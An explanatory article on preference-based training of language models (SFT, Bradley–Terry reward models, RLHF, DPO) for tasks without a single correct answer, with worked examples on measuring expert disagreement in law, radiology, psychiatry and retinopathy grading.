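# Training AI on human preferences when a task has no single correct answer

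## What preference training is and which tasks call for it

Preference training adjusts an AI model using people's judgments about which of two answers to the same task is better. Each judgment is called a preference, or comparison, and the person who makes it is called the judge. A judge may be a paid annotator with a page of instructions or a specialist with twenty years in the field. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use preference training mostly for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as summarising a document or giving advice.

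Much professional work has no answer key, for reasons that vary, as three invented cases show. A radiologist must call a small nodule on a chest scan suspicious or probably harmless. A ground truth exists (a fact or outcome, independent of the judges' opinions, against which someone can check the answer), but it is not available until a biopsy or next year's scan shows what the nodule was. A commercial lawyer drafts a clause that limits what a software supplier pays if its product fails. Only a court can rule on whether the wording holds, and no court will unless the parties have a dispute. A solicitor advises an injured client on whether to accept an offer of £80,000. If the client accepts, nobody learns what a trial would have brought. If she refuses and wins £60,000, the advice to refuse may still have been sound, because a reasonable gamble can lose. Two experienced solicitors may also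 disagree about whether good advice should seek the highest expected sum or an end to two years of worry, and no verdict settles that.

The radiologist's answer may be known after a year, but the solicitor's will not be. A developer who wants to train a model for either task still has to give it something to learn from.

### Five training signals for one clause

The lawyer's liability clause can yield any of five signals.

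| Signal | What it consists of | For the liability clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | One answer or category that stands as correct for the case | "Enforceable", or "version 3 is the right one" |
| Written demonstration | A full answer for the model to imitate | A senior lawyer drafts the clause |
| Preference | A judge's statement that one of two answers is better | A lawyer reads drafts A and B and picks A |
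| Rubric score | Marks against a written list of criteria, often weighted | Three points for a cap on total liability, two for leaving fraud outside the cap, one for plain wording |
| Automatically checked result | A pass or fail from a program | The cap in the draft equals the figure in the agreed terms |

A fixed label requires the strongest judgment from the developer, because labeling one of four decent drafts as correct makes the other three wrong. A preference requires a much weaker judgment. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong. He also gives the usual practical argument for comparisons, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An automatic check is the hardest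 signal to dispute, but it covers only the part of the task that a program can test. For example, a program can confirm that a contract clause contains the right figure, but the clause may still be a bad deal.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given answers. It starts from a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text. The developer supplies a task and the lawyer's clause, and the training procedure adjusts the model until that clause becomes more probable as a reply. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For one demonstration the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

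$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the demonstration, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The model $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to answers, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. If the model gives the lawyer's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training averages the loss over all demonstrations. The same formula applies to a fixed label, which counts as a one-word answer.

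Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this the behaviourist approach, since the model copies what good answers look like and nobody has to spell out what makes them good. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. In a contract, the loss may penalise writing "shall" for "will" as heavily as leaving out a "not". They add that SFT pushes probability onto every demonstration, including the poor ones. If four lawyers each draft the clause, the model moves towards a mixture of all four drafts, including the weakest.

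### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields only a winner. To train on many comparisons, developers usually turn them into one score per answer with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% because only the difference counts, so a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

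Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the difference between two answers' scores from people's votes. If seven out of ten lawyers prefer draft A, the difference that best fits their votes is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether all ten wavered because they found the drafts nearly equal, or seven who act for suppliers firmly chose A and three who act for customers firmly chose B. The formula treats a split vote as a sign that the answers are close in quality, and this is its most important assumption for contested professional work. Lambert goes further in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. He argues that essentially none of the conditions economists set for representing a person's preferences with one number holds here, because preferences drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions.

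### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second model, trained on judgments to predict how judges would rate any answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), describes the three-step version that later work used as a template.

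They first hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations, with some 13,000 training prompts. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, over 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, ranking nine yields 36. On these pairs the team trained the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters, with the loss

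$$L_R(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With the scores 2 and 1 from above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge did choose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B.

For the last step the team took 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model towards higher scores. In its standard form the objective is

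$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks $x$ and over answers $y$ that the model generates, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model differs from the starting model. It is zero if the two assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

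"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for penalising a model as it drifts from the version it started from. The penalty discourages the model from giving only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without it, training is more likely to lead to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers falls.

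How high to set $\beta$ looks like a technical detail, but on tasks with several defensible answers it decides how many of them survive. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the starting model write drafts A and B equally often, and let their scores again be 2 and 1, so that 27% of judges would pick B. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal trained model writes A 73% of the time when it writes one of the two, in line with the judges. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it writes A about 22,000 times as often as B. A draft that more than a quarter of the lawyers preferred has all but gone.

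### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model. Rafailov's team solved the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same task, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the model's own probabilities. Let $\rho_w$ be the probability of the preferred answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is then

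$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

again averaged over all pairs. In practice the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, computes the probability of both answers under the copy and under the model in training, and adjusts the latter. At the outset the two agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Say $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred draft and halved that of the rejected one. The bracket is then 0.69, the implied chance that a judge prefers the first draft is two in three, and the loss has fallen to 0.41. Only the gap matters, so the loss can also fall while both drafts become less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster.

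DPO spares the developer from training a reward model and running reinforcement learning, but it keeps the penalty for drifting and the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it treats a split vote exactly as RLHF does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty enters through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO-based RLHF at summarization, dialogue and controlling sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

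### From crime surveys to chatbots

Learning from human comparisons is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, had 266 Chicago students compare nineteen offences in all 171 possible pairs and turned the proportions into a scale of seriousness. The scale measured seriousness as the students judged it, and Thurstone allowed that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their formula for paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the idea to modern machine learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), seeking a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned a backflip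 from about an hour of this feedback. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries, using 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Two years later Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, and their contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values at large.

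By 2026, preferences were one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, developers reward a model when a program confirms the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), the method's success also exposed a gap, because no program can determine correctness in open-ended work. Developers increasingly fill this gap with rubrics, often used with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. The signals can also be combined, and Lambert describes preference pairs that need no human, such as a correct solution paired with an incorrect one. The lawyer's equivalent would be a draft with the agreed cap paired with a draft with the wrong figure.

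Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human judgment goes into today's leading models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data. Lambert adds that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. For a professional task, this may mean that no radiologist or solicitor has looked at any of the pairs of responses being compared.

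### The order of work

The decisions below are in roughly the order that someone running or auditing such training faces them. The early ones matter most, because no loss function can recover a disagreement that the collection form didn't record.

1. Test the task. Several professionals answer the same cases independently, which shows how far they agree beyond chance, and someone finds out whether a later outcome could settle any of the cases.
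2. Choose the signal. Where an outcome or an automatic check exists, use it, and keep preferences for the remainder.
3. Collect the judgments. This means deciding who judges, on what instructions, and whether a judge may decline to choose. Thurstone made his students pick one offence even if they had to guess. Christiano and colleagues accepted ties, and left out pairs that a judge could not compare.
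4. Combine them. Record which judge gave which judgment, so that a split of seven to three stays visible until somebody decides what to do about it.
5. Train, usually with SFT first and then RLHF or DPO, and write down the starting model and $\beta$.
6. Check the result with people who supplied none of the training data. When Ouyang and colleagues did this for their reward models, accuracy fell from 72.4% on the contractors whose judgments they had trained on to 69.6% on others.
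7. Decide on use. A model may please every judge on the panel and still be unfit to advise the client with the £80,000 offer.

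## Checking whether a task has one correct answer

Professionals can disagree about a case even when it has one correct answer. Two radiologists may disagree about a nodule because one of them was tired, because neither had last year's scan, because one sends more patients for biopsy than the other, or because one reads the image alone and the other also weighs the patient's age and wishes. In all four cases, the recorded answers are the same, one yes and one no. A developer who buys judgments without knowing why they differ may average away a real difference of professional opinion, or preserve a disagreement that a clearer form would have removed.

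The check is a small trial before the purchase. Three or more professionals judge the same hundred or so cases, each working alone with the same material. The cases should include borderline ones, and any AI answers should come from the model the developer plans to train. Someone then measures agreement separately for each question on the form and reviews the disagreements to find their causes. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend a pilot of this kind and distinguish three sorts of task. Some have an answer that can be read directly from the material, such as how often a name occurs in a document. Some allow clear guidelines but leave real ambiguities, such as what a blurred picture shows. Others require judges to draw on their own experience and beliefs, such as deciding what counts as sexist language. Kraus and Kroll would correct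 disagreement about the name count but keep disagreement about sexist language as information. The lawyer's liability clause contains all three sorts: the figure in the cap, the losses it covers, and whether the client should accept it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors read 100 scans and answer yes or no to the question of whether the patient needs a biopsy. Both say yes on 40 and both say no on 30. They split on the other 30, 15 each way. Their raw agreement is 70%, but some of that would happen by luck. Each doctor says yes to 55 scans. Two doctors who said yes to 55% of scans at random would both say yes on 30.25% of them and both say no on 20.25%, so they would agree on 50.5%. Cohen's kappa removes this share. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

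$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} = 0.39$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With only 100 scans, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.58.

Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. If both doctors say yes on only 5 scans and no on 65, and again split on 30, raw agreement is still 70%. But kappa falls to 0.06, because two doctors who usually say no will often agree by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, also gives a definition of chance in which each doctor tosses a fair coin, which makes kappa 0.40 in both examples. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the table of the doctors' answers.

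Before the fifth edition of the psychiatric diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, Regier, Narrow and colleagues tested agreement in this way by having pairs of clinicians interview the same patients on separate occasions at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), they report that kappa for adult patients was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. It was 0.28 for major depression, 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder and -0.004 for a proposed mix of anxiety and depression. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients told the two clinicians different things. Kappa also varied widely between centres. For mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, so a published kappa for a diagnosis is a poor guide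 to how well another panel will agree about other patients.

Cohen's kappa covers two judges and categories. For scores on a scale, analysts often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

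Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The judges' term is large if some judges are consistently stricter than others, and the last term covers all remaining variation. A second version of the formula leaves out the judges' term. If its value is much higher than the first version's, the judges differ mainly in strictness.

Krippendorff's alpha suits panels where some judges skip some cases, and it works for both categories and scales. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between judges on the same case and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from all the scores. Krippendorff advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative, which can look like open conflict between judges. If two judges give every answer a 4 and a third gives every answer a 2, alpha is about -0.5, although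 no judge has ranked any answer above another.

### Four causes and a test for each

A slip is a judgment that the person who made it would not stand by, such as a wrong click or a hasty call at the end of a shift. To check for slips, researchers can give each professional some of the same cases again a few weeks later, without showing the first answers. How often a doctor agrees with herself roughly limits how often colleagues can agree with her, and self-agreement can be low. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

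However, a judge may also give a different answer because she has changed her mind. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts score business proposals and then score some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by one. The team takes this as a sign that experts' standards change over time. They don't state how many scores they compared, and since all three figures are exact eighths, the number may have been very small. Researchers can distinguish a slip from a changed mind by showing the judge both of her answers and asking which one stands. She will disown a slip and give reasons for a changed mind. Slips tend to cancel out over several judges, so a fixed label can still be valid despite them. If the experts' standards have changed, their earlier judgments may no longer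 describe what they want.

The second cause of disagreement is missing information, which each judge fills in with a different guess about the patient or the client. Borgohain and Mariathas found signs of this in HealthBench, a large dataset in which physicians mark whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%. Perhaps doctors can agree that a good reply admits the uncertainty, so a question with no known answer may still have an agreed best response. These are correlations, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A developer can test the cause directly by adding the missing facts to the contested cases,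 asking the same people again and counting how many disagreements disappear. If most do, the developer should fix the cases before buying labels or preferences.

Threshold disagreement means that judges order cases alike but draw the line between categories at different points. To test for it, ask each judge to rank the cases, and compare the rank orders. Two radiologists may put twenty nodules in the same order of suspicion, yet one sends the top twelve for biopsy and the other only the top six. They agree about the nodules and disagree about when to operate on a suspicion, which a hospital can settle as a matter of policy. Yes-or-no answers already give a hint. If only the cut-off differed, every split would go the same way, because the stricter doctor's yeses would all lie among the other's. The 15 splits each way in the example rule that out as the whole explanation. Had the same doctor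 said yes in all 30, kappa would have been 0.44, barely higher, with a quite different likely cause. (Statistical models can estimate each judge's cut-off, and they matter for the choice between labels and comparisons.)

Framework disagreement remains when judges rank answers differently because they hold different professional views of what a good answer is. For example, the solicitors disagree about what advice on the £80,000 offer should aim for. In such cases no single label is correct, and adding judges only gives a more precise average of the two views. Interviewing the professionals about specific cases where they disagreed tests for this. The interviewer asks what each professional looked at first, what would have changed their answer, and whether their colleague's answer was a mistake or a different approach.

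An interview records what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do. Lin's team asked nine experts to write down their criteria and then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the written criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. In the worst case, the share of exact matches fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. This is weak evidence that expert judgment is hard to put into words, because the experiment used one small model and one editing technique, and the experts wrote their criteria after they had scored. But it is enough reason to check interviews against behaviour. If a solicitor says she puts certainty first, someone should use that to predict her choices on twenty new cases and see how often the predictions are right.

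It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. *Classifying the diagnosis of study participants in clinical trials* (van Engelen, Kanglie and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar approach for 240 emergency patients with suspected lung disease. Two medical students diagnosed each patient independently, using a handbook of 26 defined diagnoses. They agreed in 107 cases and disagreed in 108. They discussed each disagreement with a more senior doctor for up to ten minutes, which settled 76. The remaining 57 patients, including 25 whom the students had referred directly, went to a panel of specialists. To check the method, the panel also rediagnosed 60 patients it had not seen, and differed at least partly from the original diagnosis in 14 cases. Four of these differences were due to procedural errors or catch-all categories such as "pain of unknown origin", and the other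 ten were true disagreements.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran much of this procedure on a high-stakes task with no answer key. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, covering ten kinds of risk, and collected 360 replies from four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

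| Criterion | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | -0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | -0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | -0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | -0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
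| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are below 0.40, so they count as poor under the convention that Jafari and colleagues follow. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556. By the ICC formula, reaching 0.75 for boundaries, which counts as excellent under the same convention, would take the average of about 32 such psychiatrists. That average would be stable, but it might still not match any psychiatrist's opinion.

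The psychiatrists disagreed strongly about replies on the most dangerous subjects. Their scores lay on average 0.598 points from their mean for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for attention deficit disorder. Disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602, although Jafari's team calls suicide and self-harm the most contested category. These averages also differ little, with only 0.137 points between suicidal thoughts and attention deficit disorder. The pattern is more striking among individual replies, where the six with the widest disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm.

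In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the psychiatrists described three clinical outlooks. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed a reply that avoided it. Expert B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the person close the chat. Expert C stressed that the same reply may suit one culture and be wrong for another. The experts disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system. C gave a high score only when the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

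The team concludes that the judges disagree on principle and that further training can't remove the disagreement. The interviews support this, but the study doesn't rule out other causes. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how many scores were slips. The team did not publish a comparison of rank orders, and a judge who gives nearly everything a 2 produces a negative alpha largely through strictness. The scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. Its level 2 for boundaries reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and no level fits a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C and A may just have handled such replies differently. Missing information also contributed, as Expert B explained when he or she said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Adding a short patient history to the contested replies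 would have shown how much it contributed.

Strictness alone would have made C's scores low throughout, but C gave the lowest scores of the three judges for empathy and boundaries and the highest on both harm criteria. In the scoring guide, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies safer than the other two judges did, but less adequate. (The paper's discussion takes high harm scores to mean more harm, the reverse of its guide.) This pattern suggests that C interpreted the criteria differently or held each to a different standard, but it does not show that the three judges would rank the replies differently.

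Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could settle such cases, because it presupposes that there is a correct answer. In the Dutch trial, only one of the 108 discussed cases went to the specialists for lack of a consensus, but those judges could consult a handbook and test results, while the psychiatrists had only a single reply to an invented message. There were also only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and another panel might have disagreed in different ways or agreed more. The team has published its data, so anyone can compare the rank orders.

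How much experts disagree is also likely to depend on which model wrote the answers. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores for GPT-5's replies were on average 0.921 points from their mean, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. A trial run on one model's answers may therefore misjudge how much experts would disagree about another's.

### Why later outcomes rarely settle the matter

Whether a brief won its case is not a reliable substitute for the panel's judgment, because a strong brief can lose due to a poor witness or facts that no lawyer could change. Suppose strong briefs win 60% of the time and weak ones 50%, and take one of each from two similar cases. The strong brief wins and the weak one loses 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 20% of the time. In the other half of the pairs, both win or both lose. So when the results differ, the weak brief is the winner two times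 in five. Showing reliably that strong briefs win more often would take nearly 400 cases with each kind of brief.

Outcome data is also incomplete. A patient whose nodule the radiologist calls harmless usually has no biopsy, so biopsy results mostly cover nodules that someone already suspected. Other outcomes come too late. Expert A gave the example of a reply that reassures a user who is in fact ill, which may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years.

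An outcome can serve as ground truth if it can be used to answer the same question the professional answered and is available for every case, whatever the professional decided. The Dutch doctors diagnosed their patients from records that extended to 28 days after the emergency visit, and follow-up was complete for all 240 patients. In the nodule example, later scans of every patient could show whether the nodule was cancer, but not whether recommending a biopsy was sound advice on the day.

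### Splitting off the parts that can be checked

Most professional answers mix facts with judgment, and a developer can separate them by asking what would settle each statement. In a legal brief, a database search can show whether a cited case exists, and a text search can show whether the quoted words appear in it. A lawyer has to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument, though competent lawyers will often agree. Whether to lead with that case is a matter of judgment. In a treatment plan, a program can check the dose against the safe maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function, if the record lists both. Doctors and the patient have to decide whether a frail 88-year-old should take the drug at all.

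The developer should remove answers that fail a hard check before professionals compare the rest. Otherwise a fluent brief with an invented case may win because the professional comparing it did not look the case up, and the reward model will learn from that vote. The developer should then measure agreement again on the remaining answers, since perfect agreement about citations can obscure disagreement about strategy. Agreement can vary this much even within a single diagnostic task. In van Engelen and colleagues' study, students using the same handbook reached a kappa of 0.78 for pneumonia caught outside hospital but only 0.43 for other infections of the lower airways.

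Writing more detailed rules for the remaining cases can increase agreement while making the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted judges to agree on how violent television programmes were. The judges did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

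## When comparing two cases works better than labelling each one

If professionals' labels conflict mainly because they use different cut-offs, as with the two radiologists who ranked the nodules in the same order, a developer can avoid much of the conflict by asking them to compare cases instead. How much this helps depends on how far apart the cut-offs are and how much the cases differ.

### A model with cut-points

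Suppose each case has a hidden severity $s$. A doctor who looks at it perceives $s$ plus some noise, which follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ and is new at every look. Doctor $j$ labels the case as diseased if what she perceives exceeds her personal cut-point $c_j$. Then

$$P(j \text{ says yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. When she compares cases A and B, she picks whichever looked worse:

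$$P(j \text{ picks A}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

The second formula does not include the cut-point. It includes $\sqrt{2}$ because a comparison combines the noise from perceiving two cases. If a doctor perceives every case as half a unit worse than her colleagues do, she produces the same labels as a doctor whose cut-point is half a unit lower. Neither difference affects comparisons. The second formula is Thurstone's model of paired comparison. The Bradley–Terry model has nearly the same shape but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

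Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the two cases have severities of 3 and 5, and the two doctors have cut-points of 4 and 6. The second case is one unit above the first doctor's cut-point and one unit below the second doctor's, so the first says yes 84% of the time and the second 16%. Both say yes in 13% of readings and both say no in another 13%, so they agree on the label about 27% of the time, less than the 50% they would get by flipping coins. On the milder case they agree 84% of the time, since both usually say no. If they are instead asked which case is worse, the gap is 2 and $2/\sqrt{2}$ is 1.41, so each doctor picks the second case 92% of the time. They then agree about 86% of the time, nearly always because both are right.

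Much of that agreement comes from the distance between the cases. If the severities are 5 and 5.2, each doctor picks the worse case only 56% of the time, and they agree about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Labels don't help these two doctors either. But two doctors who shared a cut-point of 4 would agree 73% of the time on the label for the case at 5 and 80% of the time on the label for the case at 5.2. For them, labels produce far more agreement than comparisons, though much of it would count as chance under kappa.

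### Plus disease

Babies born very early can develop retinopathy of prematurity, a growth of abnormal blood vessels in the retina that can blind them. Doctors decide whether to treat it mainly by looking for plus disease, in which the vessels at the back of the eye are wide and twisted beyond a certain degree. There is also a middle category, pre-plus, between normal and plus, but no physical feature of the eye marks where one category ends and the next begins.

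The BOOST II trials of oxygen levels for premature infants showed how much can depend on those borders. Doctors treated the eye disease in 153 of 798 infants in the United Kingdom (19.2%), 75 of 975 in Australia (7.7%) and 23 of 306 in New Zealand (7.5%). The infants were very similar, and all the ophthalmologists had been told to use the same definition. Fleck, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, tested whether the doctors differed. They selected 42 eye examinations from the British trial, each with one to five photographs. Seven readers from the UK and eleven from Australia and New Zealand graded them online without clinical information. On average, the UK readers identified plus disease in 14.1 examinations, and the Australian and New Zealand readers in 8.5. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a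 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 examinations. The UK readers would have treated 13.9 of the 42, and the others 9.4.

A modest difference in cut-points could produce these numbers. If perceived severity follows a normal curve, a reader who calls 14.1 of 42 cases "plus" has a cut-point 0.42 standard deviations above the average case, while a reader who calls 8.5 of them "plus" has one 0.83 above.

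Slips explain little of the disagreement between readers. Six examinations appeared twice, and readers largely repeated their own grades for plus disease, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 in the UK group and 0.81 in the other. (Weighted kappa penalises confusing normal with plus more than confusing neighbouring categories.) There were only six repeats, though, and readers may have remembered them. Between readers, kappa was only 0.20 in the UK group and 0.45 in the other. Fleck and colleagues also used six outside specialists as a gold standard, but the specialists agreed with one another even less, with a kappa of 0.18. These results fit the threshold model, but the readers gave only labels, so the study doesn't show that they would have put the eyes in the same order.

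Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, tested whether experts agree more when they compare images than when they label them. Six experts, each with at least ten years of experience, labelled 34 images as normal, pre-plus or plus, and also compared them in pairs for severity. The team turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method from chess, which raises the rating of the image judged more severe and lowers the other's, by more if the result was unexpected. For the labels, the mean weighted kappa between experts was 0.27, with a range from 0.06 to 0.63. For the rankings, the mean correlation between experts was 0.84, and the lowest for any pair of experts was 0.74.

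These two numbers overstate the advantage of comparing, because they measure different things. Kappa falls when one expert is stricter than another, but a correlation does not. A ranking also draws on many judgments of each image, while a label is only one. The 34 images form 561 pairs, so an expert who judges every pair sees each image 33 times, and her errors partly cancel out. When the team instead ordered the images by their average label, the result correlated at 0.92 with the order from comparisons. The labels therefore contained nearly the same ranking, but it took several experts' labels to recover it.

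In a companion study under the same main title, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, the same research group, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, had eight experts label the 34 images and a larger set of 100. The experts matched a consensus diagnosis for 80% to 94% of the larger set, but for only 29% to 79% of the 34 images. According to the trade magazine Ophthalmology Times, individual experts called between 6 and 29 of the 100 images plus disease. Campbell's team then ordered the images by average label and found that the experts switched from normal to pre-plus, and from pre-plus to plus, at different points, though each expert was consistent. A statistical model that adds an effect of the image to an effect of the expert explained 82% of the variation in labels on one set and 66% on the other.

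Together, the two studies are strong evidence that these experts disagree mostly about cut-points. The second study alone would be weaker evidence, because the team built its order of severity from the same labels it was explaining. The first study provides an order based on separate judgments.

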